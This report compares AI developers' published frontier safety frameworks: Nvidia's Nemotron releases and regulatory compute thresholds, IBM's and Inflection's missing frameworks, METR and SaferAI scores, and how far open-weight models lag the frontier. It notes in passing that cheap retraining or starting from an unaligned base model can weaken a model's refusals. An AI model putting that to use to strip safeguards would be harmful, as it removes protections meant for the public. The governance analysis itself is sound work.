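In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance for businesses on the risks of open-weight models. Nvidia has also worked with Microsoft, Hugging Face, MITRE and others on Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for problems such as bias, weak cybersecurity and data leaks. Scale AI says Model Risk Bench was released alongside the guidance, although Hintze reported that it would come out in mid-December. The tests should help customers choose and improve a model, but they can't replace testing by Nvidia before release, because the weights are already public by the time customers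 run the tests.

### Whether the law reaches these models

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models need the most oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

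Nvidia's published figures are enough for a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error:

**6 × 55 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations**

That is about two-thirds of the EU threshold and a fifteenth of California's. The model's mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its 550 billion parameters for each token. If it used all of them, the total would be ten times higher, which is well over the EU threshold but still under California's.

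This estimate leaves out the later training, which also counts. The worked examples, about 70 billion tokens, add less than 1%. Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because Nvidia doesn't give the number of steps. In the main stage, each step used 8,192 answers of up to 64,000 tokens. Producing an answer and learning from it takes roughly eight operations per parameter for each token, so even if every answer had been the maximum length, Nvidia would have needed over 14,000 steps to reach the EU threshold. Nvidia also trained more than ten specialised models to teach Ultra, whose total compute it doesn't give. Ultra is probably below the threshold, but not by a wide margin.

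The smaller models are much further from 10²⁵ operations. Nemotron 3 Super, with 12 billion active parameters, would need about 140 trillion training tokens to reach that level.

A larger successor to Ultra could easily cross the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Ultra itself would have crossed it with a little over 30 trillion training tokens, but Nvidia cut the total to 20 trillion after training became unstable. The company plans an Ultra version of Nemotron 4. If that model crosses the threshold, it won't qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions even if Nvidia publishes the weights, because those exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

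For now, Nvidia's framework is stricter than either law. Ultra supports Nvidia's case against relying on compute, since it belongs at the framework's highest level but falls below both compute thresholds. The stricter framework only helps if Nvidia applies it to Ultra, and outsiders can't check that from the technical report.

### The case for and against open release

Open release makes it easier to find a model's faults. Anyone with the right hardware can repeat Scale AI's tests on Bolt, and researchers can study how Nvidia trained Ultra to refuse requests. Many of the criticisms above are possible only because Nvidia published so much.

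Customers can also build models that Nvidia would have little reason to make. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Super for Welsh and British users. Its developers trained it on Welsh laws, debates from the Senedd (the Welsh parliament) and 20,000 conversations in Welsh, along with more general material. The data totalled about 700 million tokens, while the initial training of a large model takes trillions.

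Retraining takes little computing power, which is also the main danger. If Scale AI can strengthen a model's refusals this way, somebody else can probably weaken them just as easily. With Ultra, they could even start from the base version, which never had the safety training. Base models are worse at following instructions, so this takes some skill, but Nvidia has already done the expensive pretraining.

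Nvidia can't undo a release either, because other people will have copies. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, for example, offers compressed versions of Bolt that people can run on their own Mac or Linux computers, and these would keep working if Nvidia deleted Bolt.

The best defence of Ultra's release is that it changed little. Kimi K2.6 and other open models were already at least as good at most of the tasks Nvidia tested, so keeping Ultra private would have done little to hinder an attacker. This argument probably holds for Ultra, but Nvidia can't rely on it indefinitely. Nvidia advertises "frontier accuracy" for Nemotron 4 Super, and the better its models become, the less likely it is that someone else has already released an equally dangerous one.

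Nvidia could first offer Nemotron 4 Super for a few weeks on the website where it already lets people try its models, let outsiders test it for dangerous abilities, and then publish the weights along with the results and the MR level. This would keep most of the benefits of openness and give Nvidia a chance to catch mistakes. Its framework suggests starting with a small audience, and the model isn't due until early 2027, so there is time to arrange this.

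## IBM and Inflection: signatories without a dedicated frontier framework

IBM and Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and neither has published a safety framework for severe risks. IBM responded by describing how it already managed AI. Inflection does not seem to have responded, although it had published a frontier safety policy about seven months before it signed.

### What IBM published

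In a newsroom post, IBM made the carefully worded claim that its governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives." IBM didn't go through the commitments one by one or claim to have met them. It also didn't say that it had no frontier models, which would have been the simplest explanation for having no thresholds.

METR has described both why IBM wrote the post and what it contains. In a footnote to its March 2025 comparison of frameworks, METR put IBM and Samsung among companies that had published "similar documents" in response to Seoul. On its list of policies, METR is more critical of the contents and writes that IBM summarised its existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". METR kept the footnote in the December 2025 edition of the comparison, so it probably hasn't changed its mind.

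General governance determines who reviews a model, which rules they apply and what records they keep. IBM could do all of this well and still not have decided how to respond if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### How IBM governs its models

IBM's ethics board, now called the Responsible Technology Board, sets standards for how the company develops and uses AI and other new technologies, such as quantum computing. Its co-chairs, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance to the brakes on a car, which let the driver go faster. IBM doesn't explain what would lead the board to slow or stop a project.

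The board works from four "pillars": transparency, fairness, robustness and privacy. Robustness includes coping with cyberattacks and unpredictable behaviour by other AI systems. IBM comes closest to addressing severe misuse under fairness, where it writes that AI should avoid "executing harmful actions".

IBM applies these principles through its Integrated Governance Program. Together with the company's data management, the programme helps staff trace which data went into which model. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the company tracks the origin and licences of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. If a dataset turned out to contain private medical records, for instance, good documentation would help IBM find the models trained on it.

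The same records could help with severe risks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended data controls partly to find and remove training data likely to give models dangerous abilities. IBM has much of what it would need to do this, but doesn't describe using it for this purpose.

For its Granite models, IBM published a Responsible Use Guide in October 2024. It sets out four steps:

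1. data preparation
2. training and alignment
3. model evaluation and vulnerabilities screening
4. continuous feedback and iterative improvements

Dangerous-capability evaluations would belong in the third step. In its summary of the guide, IBM mentions catalogues of risks, tools for reducing them and the models' energy use, but no test result that would stop a release.

IBM also offers Granite Guardian, a set of models that check prompts and responses for risks. IBM releases them for free under the Apache 2.0 licence, and businesses can use them with any developer's model. Like Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, they protect only the people who choose to run them.

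### What the ISO certificate covers

IBM has since obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, processes and safeguards with which an organisation runs its AI. The certificate covers IBM's management system for its Granite language models. Schellman, an accredited certification company, completed the process in under three months and reported no "non-conformities", meaning requirements of the standard that IBM had failed to meet.

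The outside audit provides more assurance than a company's own description of its procedures would. The auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and follows its own procedures.

But the standard sets requirements for the organisation, not for what its models can do. An auditor can confirm that IBM has a process for assessing risks without testing whether Granite could help a novice grow a pathogen. The standard also lets companies decide how much risk to accept, so a company with no threshold for biological weapons can pass with a perfect score. Gauthier and Leist, who both work for IBM, write that IBM's processes "meet the highest levels of scrutiny". That may be true of how IBM manages risk, but the certificate is not evidence about severe risks from its models.

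### The case for IBM

IBM's best argument would be that its models aren't capable enough to need thresholds. Companies use IBM's Granite models to search their documents, answer customers' questions and run routine workflows, and more capable models are easy to get elsewhere. The UK government's original guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, supports this argument. It describes its recommendations as a menu for "a very small number of AI organisations" at the cutting edge, and says that responsible capability scaling, from which safety frameworks developed, was not designed for less capable systems.

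IBM's argument is mostly about openness. It says that a model's vulnerabilities are more likely to be found and fixed when outsiders can inspect it. Its Granite models have ranked in the top five of Stanford's index of how openly developers describe their models. IBM and Meta also founded the AI Alliance, which had more than 140 member organisations by February 2025 and runs a working group on trust and safety.

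Openness helps with faults that users want fixed, such as bias or vulnerability to hidden instructions. It helps much less against people who want to misuse a model, because they can keep using the old version. This matters little while Granite is weak, so the case for openness depends on the argument that Granite's capabilities are limited.

IBM doesn't say how it would notice if that changed. It could explain this in one page by stating how far Granite is from the frontier, choosing a test that takes little effort to run and would show Granite getting closer, and promising to set thresholds before Granite gets there. Magic did roughly this with its coding score. METR has written an example called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which it offers as an illustration, not a recommendation. IBM is far larger than Magic and could easily afford the work.

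### IBM's practices and the Seoul commitments

| Commitment | What IBM has published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on severe risks before the Paris summit | A general account of its governance, days before the summit | Not met |
| Assess risks across a model's life | Evaluation, vulnerability screening and later feedback for Granite | Met for ordinary risks |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Nothing | Not met, but arguably inapplicable |
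| Explain how it will choose safeguards | Data controls, safety training and Granite Guardian | Partly met, since no threshold determines which safeguards a model needs |
| Explain what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, including when it will halt | Nothing | Not met, but arguably inapplicable |
| Keep investing in safety methods | Free toolkits, university partnerships and the AI Alliance | Mostly met |
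| Assign responsibility inside the company | The board and the Integrated Governance Program | Met |
| Report publicly | Information on Granite's data, training and governance | Mostly met |
| Explain how outsiders take part | The ISO audit and work with open-source developers | Mostly met |

IBM could say that more of these commitments don't apply to it, since they cover only frontier models, but its promise to publish is harder to dismiss.

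IBM does best on the commitments that a careful business supplier would want to keep anyway. It omitted thresholds and halting conditions, which could one day force it to hold back a product it wanted to sell. The omission probably gave up little safety in 2025, since Granite was far from the frontier. But it also left customers and governments with no way to know when Granite would become capable enough to need them.

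### Inflection's policy of 2023

Inflection has publicly expressed concern about severe AI risks. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded the company in 2022. In July 2023 it joined six larger companies in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) warned that AI might overtake people at every cognitive task within a decade or so, and gave safety as the reason for founding the company. The company also hoped that the voluntary measures would lead to "comprehensive regulation".

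CFG, a European think tank, reported that in September 2023 Suleyman expected Inflection to train models 100 times larger than the most advanced of the day within 18 months.

Before its first AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers for their policies in nine areas of safety, and it listed Inflection among the seven that replied. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) promised to increase the size of models in phases and to check that they were safe at each step. A dedicated team would test every model before launch, and a model that failed the company's internal standards could not be released. This arrangement is better than Cohere's because the team didn't answer to the people who built the products, and it could delay a launch or scrap a feature.

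Outside mental health professionals also tested how Inflection's models handled difficult conversations, and another outside group assessed whether they posed a biosecurity risk. Inflection was expanding this work to chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers. After launch, staff watched for misuse around the clock, and automatic "tripwires" alerted them to behaviour such as systematic attempts to get around the safeguards.

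This was much closer to a safety framework than IBM's post, but it had no capability thresholds. Inflection's examples of its launch standards were about content, such as hateful or explicit answers, and it didn't say what biosecurity result would count as a failure. Inflection could block a launch but set no condition for stopping the training of a dangerous model.

Inflection could have tried to count this document towards its Seoul promise, though METR doesn't count it. When the UK government announced the commitments, it asked for frameworks from companies "where they have not done so already", so an older policy could in principle qualify. Inflection's would still have needed thresholds and a plan for what to do when a model crossed them.

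### Signing after the staff had left

Most of the people who would have carried out the policy left less than five months after it was published. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced on 19 March 2024 that Suleyman and Simonyan were leaving to start a new AI division at Microsoft. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had hired "almost all of Inflection's team" and licensed its intellectual property. In its 4 September decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA treated the hiring as a kind of merger but allowed it.

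The number of safety team members who stayed is not public. If "almost all" of them left too, the company could hardly have kept up the testing and round-the-clock monitoring it had described in October.

Inflection, however, remained an independent company and kept its models. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as chief executive, said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that Microsoft had received a copy of the code but no user information.

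Inflection's missing framework is harder to excuse because the company signed two months after the departures, when White's team already knew about them. Inflection was also still presenting itself as a leading developer. On 20 May, the day before Britain announced the signatories, White (2024) claimed in *Redefining the Future of AI* that Inflection's model was "in the top 5 of most competent LLMs".

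Inflection continued its move to business customers. Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) reported that the company limited free use of its chatbot, Pi, in August 2024. It also removed Pi from WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal to save money, but this worked less well than it hoped because many loyal users moved to Pi's own apps, discovered they could talk to it aloud, and used it more. In October, the company opened its models to outside developers and described itself as "refounded" with a mission to serve businesses.

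### Whether Inflection still trains large models

Inflection has trained models since its founders left. In *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot*, Vibhu Mittal (2025), the company's chief technology officer, wrote that a new team had resumed training, at first with smaller models for businesses, and that a new family of mixture-of-experts models was almost ready. These would range from models that run on a phone to ones that need large groups of servers.

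White told Tech Brew the same month that Inflection would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs (the chips that train most AI models). He called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence "a distraction for us". But he said the company was still producing models with more parameters than its earlier ones, and described them as state-of-the-art. He also counted Inflection among seven leading frontier model builders.

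These claims may have been overstated. The only test Mittal named was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. Leading models had scored close to the maximum for about two years, so a high score was weak evidence that Inflection was at the frontier.

White's description still creates a problem for the company, because he called Inflection a leader in frontier models a month after the Paris deadline passed in February 2025. If he was right, the company's promise required a framework. If the description was only marketing, Inflection could have said that it no longer built such models and explained what this meant for its promise.

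There is less evidence about what Inflection has trained since. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced that Pi runs on "custom fine-tuned models", meaning existing models trained further for a particular purpose. It didn't specify who made the original models. Inflection AI's *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence* mentions distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, from the company's own foundation models. It also describes building frontier models as part of its "legacy". Inflection probably now adapts models more than it trains large new ones, but neither page rules out new ones.

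In the July announcement, Inflection also returned to consumer products. A new service, Pi Journeys, uses people's contacts and relationships to help them through events such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative. A model below the frontier can still give bad advice to someone in distress, or influence a person who has come to trust it. Inflection's 2023 work with mental health professionals would be useful here, and Inflection could use an updated policy to show whether that work has continued.

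### What is left of Inflection's promise

White's interview, Mittal's post and the July 2026 announcement don't mention the Seoul commitments, so any explanation of why Inflection hasn't published a framework is a guess. Inflection may have decided that it no longer has to publish one because it no longer builds frontier models. It may also have lost the people who would have written the framework, or not thought it worth the time of a small company with a new business to build. The last two explanations seem at least as likely as the first, since Inflection could easily have announced a deliberate decision.

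Most of the Seoul commitments are about how a company develops frontier models, so a company can stop developing them without breaking its commitments. On this view, a company that gives up frontier models has no duty to test them, but it should have its thresholds ready before it builds one again. This excuses much of what Inflection hasn't done since it changed direction, but not missing the deadline, because the company was still training large models at the time.

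AGORA's copy of the commitments includes no procedure for withdrawing. Signatories must publicly explain a change of approach, but that rule covers how a company meets the commitments, not whether it remains bound by them. Because the commitments are voluntary, Inflection could presumably leave at any time, though the principle behind that rule suggests that it should publicly explain why. The update history on the British government's page for the commitments shows no withdrawals.

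Inflection's lack of a frontier framework probably matters less for safety than it first appears, because much of the work moved to Microsoft along with the staff. Microsoft also signed the commitments and has published a framework with capability thresholds, which Inflection never had. Inflection's name on the list of signatories is still misleading, since a government or customer could reasonably take it to mean the company has a plan for severe risks. Inflection could correct this in a few sentences by stating whether it still trains frontier models and promising to publish a framework before it trains another.

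## What outside assessments found

Two outside groups have compared the published frameworks part by part, and Cohere comes last in both comparisons. METR checks whether each policy contains nine common elements. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, score how fully each one covers 65 practices. Magic has more of METR's elements than Nvidia, but Nvidia has the higher SaferAI score. Neither comparison includes IBM or Inflection, because they have no framework to compare.

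### METR's nine elements

These are the entries for the three companies in METR's December 2025 edition:

| Element | Magic | Nvidia | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | No | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No |
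| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | No | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Yes | No | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan to update the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **4** |

Six of the twelve companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

Cohere has only four of the elements, and they are less significant than they seem because almost every company has them. All twelve policies include safeguards, accountability and a plan for updates, and eleven include protection of model weights. A company can also adopt all four without deciding what would make a model too dangerous to release.

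METR seems too strict in its entry on Magic's conditions for halting deployment, perhaps because Magic only implies that it would stop, and too generous in its entry on Nvidia's conditions for halting development. If both entries changed, Magic would have eight elements and Nvidia would drop to four, the same number as Cohere.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 100% on every practice to try to distinguish vague promises from detailed ones, which a yes-or-no count can't do. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. A partial treatment with few details gets 25%, a decent one with important gaps gets 50%, and a detailed one with minor gaps gets 75%. Excellent coverage gets 90%, and coverage that meets the highest possible standard gets 100%. Promises that a company "will" do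 something score higher than statements that it "may".

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** whether the company covers the known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it decides how much risk is acceptable and sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and for safeguards.
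- **Risk treatment:** whether it describes its safeguards, shows that they are strong enough and keeps checking them.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for each score, so readers can check the results and disagree with them.

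| Dimension | Nvidia | Magic | Cohere | Median of twelve | Highest | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 14% | 12% | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 14% | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 14% | 8% | 12% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 23% | 10% | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
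| **Overall** | **16%** | **11%** | **8%** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% (last column). This is a more realistic target than 100%, because at least one company has already published a practice at that level for each criterion. Nvidia's score is about 30% of that target, Magic's 20% and Cohere's 15%.

Nvidia is above the median only in governance, where it ranks fifth and scores nearly twice as high as Google DeepMind. Governance accounts for almost three-quarters of Nvidia's overall lead over Magic. Magic scores higher than Nvidia in risk analysis, which covers capability thresholds and conditions for halting, and it is also ahead in METR's count. The two assessments are therefore closer than they appear from the totals.

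### Why each company scored as it did

Nvidia scored 75% for risk culture, the highest of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues liked its description of ongoing training, safety drills and interviews with engineers who might notice early signs of danger. It also scored 75% for its procedures after an incident, again the highest. But it scored 0% for both internal and external audits, and 0% for numerical capability thresholds because it names benchmarks without setting a score on any of them.

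Stelling and colleagues also gave Nvidia a zero for evidence that it tests its models as hard as an attacker would. They found that Nvidia doesn't discuss retraining a model for a test, or what someone could do with the weights, so its tests may underestimate the danger. This zero matters more because Nvidia releases its models' weights. OpenAI scored 90% on the same criterion.

Magic's scores reflect a policy with clear aims and few details. It got 50% for its security target, which is to make its weights extremely difficult to steal, but only 10% for the measures it would use to reach it. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "robust security controls" too general and wanted Magic to name the controls. Nvidia scored lower for its target (25%) than for its measures (50%), which include isolating the computers that store the weights and approving the software that can run on them.

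Stelling and colleagues gave Magic 50% for the frequency of its evaluations, which seems generous. They based the score on Magic's quarterly reports to its board, but those reports cover coding scores and progress on the policy. Magic set no schedule for repeating its tests for dangerous abilities.

Cohere scored 75%, the highest of any company, for prioritizing the most severe and probable risks. Stelling and colleagues praised it for assessing likelihood and severity and then explaining which risks it would focus on. This criterion is worth only 0.6% of the total, so it adds less than half a point to Cohere's overall score.

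Cohere did much worse on its reasons for leaving out other risks, scoring 10% even though it explains its exclusions more than most companies do. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should be very confident before it stops watching for a harm that could be enormous. They say Cohere should have cited the studies it found weak and said what evidence would change its mind. They also suggest that Cohere commit to helping develop the better methods it says the field needs.

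Cohere scored 0% on having a policy to halt development or deployment. This score is slightly harsh, since Cohere's "bright line" could stop some launches, but even 25% would add only 0.8 points to its total and leave it in last place.

### What the scores don't measure

Stelling and colleagues score companies on their written policies rather than their conduct. A careful company can therefore score badly because its policy is short, and a company can score well even if it breaks its promises. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised to share evaluation results.

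SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. The newer study leaves out model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them and would have an advantage. This is reasonable, but it means Cohere gets no credit for the safety results it published for Command A. Nvidia gets 50% for sharing results because it promises to store its risk data in model cards, whether or not it actually does so.

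The scores also measure whether a method exists, not whether it works. For example, Stelling and colleagues call Nvidia's formula for rating hazards "a sophisticated quantitative scoring framework" and give the company 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks. But the formula can rank a rude chatbot above a pandemic because it ignores the number of victims.

They were more sceptical of Nvidia's worked example, in which safeguards cut a risk score from 49 to 5. They objected that Nvidia doesn't explain how it reached either number or why 5 is acceptable. They still gave Nvidia 25% for linking safeguards to risk, the same as OpenAI and Meta, and more than Anthropic.

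### How much the judgements matter

Some scores are hard to reconcile with the reasons given for them. The summary of Nvidia's results lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among its strengths and "lacking risk modeling" among its weaknesses, but Nvidia scored 0% for that methodology. The notes on how often Nvidia evaluates its models mention partial credit, but that score is also 0%.

Magic's score of 10% for reporting to its board seems unfairly low, and 50% would be easy to defend. The criterion covers what information the board receives and how often. Magic specifies both, but Nvidia got the same score for mentioning only "consistent communication channels" that keep the right people informed.

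These problems have little effect on the totals because no criterion is worth more than 5%. Correcting Magic's score for board reports, for instance, would add about a third of a point. The three companies' low scores are therefore fairly reliable, but several small judgements could easily account for a gap of a few points between two of them.

The weights are a bigger concern. Each criterion's share of the total is the product of the weights above it, so numerical capability thresholds are worth:

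**25% × 65% × 30% × 45% = 2.2%**

An oversight body outside the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, is worth 2.5%. This seems backwards, because an oversight body has much less to enforce if the company hasn't decided which test results would be unacceptable. If Magic set perfect numerical thresholds for every threat, its overall score would rise only from 11% to about 13%.

SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it assessed, G42's, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this several times. SaferAI's involvement doesn't change the three companies' own scores. Without G42, the median would still be 18%, and the 54% figure would fall by about 1.5 points, mainly because G42 is the only company with a well-developed risk committee of managers. Three of the study's authors also helped to write the 2025 scheme from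 which they took the criteria, so a company with a different but sensible approach to risk could lose points for it.

### Whether the standard is fair to companies behind the frontier

That scheme draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have spent decades learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a much younger field. But the standard seems especially demanding for Nvidia, which said it was developing no frontier models, and for Magic, which wrote its policy before it had a frontier model.

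Stelling and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but their argument for frameworks suggests a reply. They want companies to choose safeguards before a danger appears, because AI abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably. They could add that they chose companies that had published a framework under the Seoul commitments, and that Nvidia and Cohere both used the word "frontier" in the titles of their frameworks.

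Other companies' results support this reply. Stelling and colleagues identify Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as leaders in model capabilities. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside that group got the highest score. Naver, a South Korean company that scored only 10% overall, got 90% for its testing schedule because it promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Cohere and Nvidia got 0% on the same criterion and could easily make the same promise.

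Stelling and colleagues also raise a less flattering explanation for those high scores, which is that companies find it easier to publish ambitious promises when they don't expect to have to keep them. G42 can promise strict security for a very dangerous model without spending anything on it until it builds one.

It would be fairest to separate promises about the future from work a company must do now. Nvidia, Magic and Cohere could all state which model abilities would worry them, how they would detect those abilities and when they would stop. This takes little effort while their models are weak, so they deserve their low scores for leaving parts of it out. It is less reasonable to expect a small start-up like Magic to have a central risk department, or to pay outsiders to repeat its evaluations, before it has a model worth testing. Nvidia has far more money and staff, so its zeros for audits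 are harder to excuse.

The criteria disadvantage Cohere most, because its framework focuses on harms they barely cover. Its 8% score reflects how little Cohere has promised to do about severe risks, but is almost no indication of how well it protects a bank from insecure code.

### The companies that nobody scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed only published frameworks, so IBM and Inflection have no scores. Cohere has the lowest score in the table. A reader who looks only at the scores could easily conclude that Cohere had done less than IBM or Inflection, even though it published a framework.

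The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies, none of which is Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, IBM or Inflection. This is unfortunate because the index covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven experts review model cards, test results, safety incidents, companies' survey answers and how each company has responded to the Seoul commitments.

The index does suggest how a company without a framework might do. Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but hasn't published a framework, got an F for safety frameworks. The Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also have none but got a D-, largely because of the regulations they work under. IBM and Inflection would probably get a grade in this range, though IBM's outside audit and internal governance could help it in other parts of the index.

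The leaders' policies have also changed. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic applies to a policy that the company replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer includes a promise to pause unilaterally. By July, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such promises. Magic's 2024 policy still includes its promise to halt development if it passes the coding trigger before its evaluations are ready, so Magic, one of the lowest-scoring companies, may now have a firmer commitment on this point than some of the highest-scoring ones.

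The index reasonably omits Inflection, which no longer competes to build leading models. Nvidia's absence is harder to justify. The index includes DeepSeek, and Nvidia's largest Nemotron model performs about as well as DeepSeek V4 Flash on several tests of coding and science. Nvidia also publishes the model's weights, so outside reviewers could test it without waiting for the company to answer a survey.

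## Whether a model behind the frontier can still cause severe harm

Nvidia, Cohere, IBM and Inflection all have models behind the frontier, and none has set a capability threshold. The lack of thresholds hardly matters if models behind the frontier add little danger.

Most releases of models behind the frontier probably add little risk of severe harm, because an attacker could get a better model elsewhere. The exception is the first model to offer a dangerous ability without the safeguards that leading companies use. Such a model could be well behind the frontier, and a company that judged danger by how its models rank against others would release it without testing.

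### The case for excusing companies that are behind

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the extra danger a model creates compared with the tools people already have, such as the internet or other models. If a criminal can already choose from ten models that write good malware, an eleventh that writes worse malware adds almost no danger.

A company behind the frontier can also learn from the leaders, which reach each level of ability first and usually have more money and staff for testing. If millions of people have used a model for a year without a disaster, another model of similar ability is probably not very dangerous either.

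The delay also gives everyone else time to prepare. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point about cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* While only closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) have a particular hacking ability, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses. Attackers may later get the same ability from an open-weight model, but defenders will already have fixed some of the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit.

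Finally, thorough testing is expensive. One of the biology trials described below needed 153 volunteers and a laboratory for eight weeks, which would be unreasonable to require for a model that sorts invoices.

### The case for a fixed line

One argument is that a pathogen made with the second-best model is as deadly as one made with the best. On this view, a company should decide which abilities are dangerous and test its models for them, regardless of what its competitors' models can do.

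Nvidia's definition of a frontier model is relative, since a model must exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Magic's 50% score on a coding test is fixed. To see the difference, suppose that models become dangerous at ability level D, that the leaders reach D in year 1, and that another company stays one year behind them:

| Year | Leaders | Follower | Follower's duty under a relative line | Follower's duty under a fixed line at D |
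|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below D | Further below D | None | None |
| 1 | Reach D and add safeguards | Below D | None | None |
| 2 | Above D | Reaches D | None | Test and add safeguards |
| 3 | Further above D | Above D | None | Test and add safeguards |

In year 2, the follower has a model as capable as those that worried the leaders in year 1. Under the relative line, it still has no duty to test and will have none unless it takes the lead.

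Whether the follower's model adds any danger in year 2 depends on the leaders' safeguards. A supporter of the relative line could argue that it adds none, because the leaders' models have already made the ability available. But if the leaders' safeguards work, attackers can't get much use out of those models, and the follower's model could be the first to help them. The year without a disaster is also less reassuring if the safeguards prevented one.

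A company that wants to rely on marginal risk should compare its model with the best one that attackers can already use freely. Nvidia's definition does not account for how well protected rival models are.

Fixed lines are hard to set because nobody knows exactly where D is. Magic's 50%, for example, marked the limit of public models in 2024, not a known level of danger. D can also change, since better vaccines or faster software updates would raise it and cheaper laboratory equipment would lower it. A company would have to revise its fixed line from time to time, but it should do so because of new evidence about harm, not because a competitor has released a better model.

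### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Researchers estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by scoring it on a set of tests and finding the date when a closed model first did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

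Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made this comparison for every day from January to late May 2026. Because its scores are uncertain, it re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. By this generous standard, the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months.

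The choice of tests can matter even more. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested that the model was about two months behind the leaders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, put the gap at eight. Its tests included some that weren't public, and it analysed the results as if the models were students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each question a difficulty, related by:

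**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. Open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private ones are probably a better guide.

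AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattacks in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Source | Period | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
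| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, including private tests | 8 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

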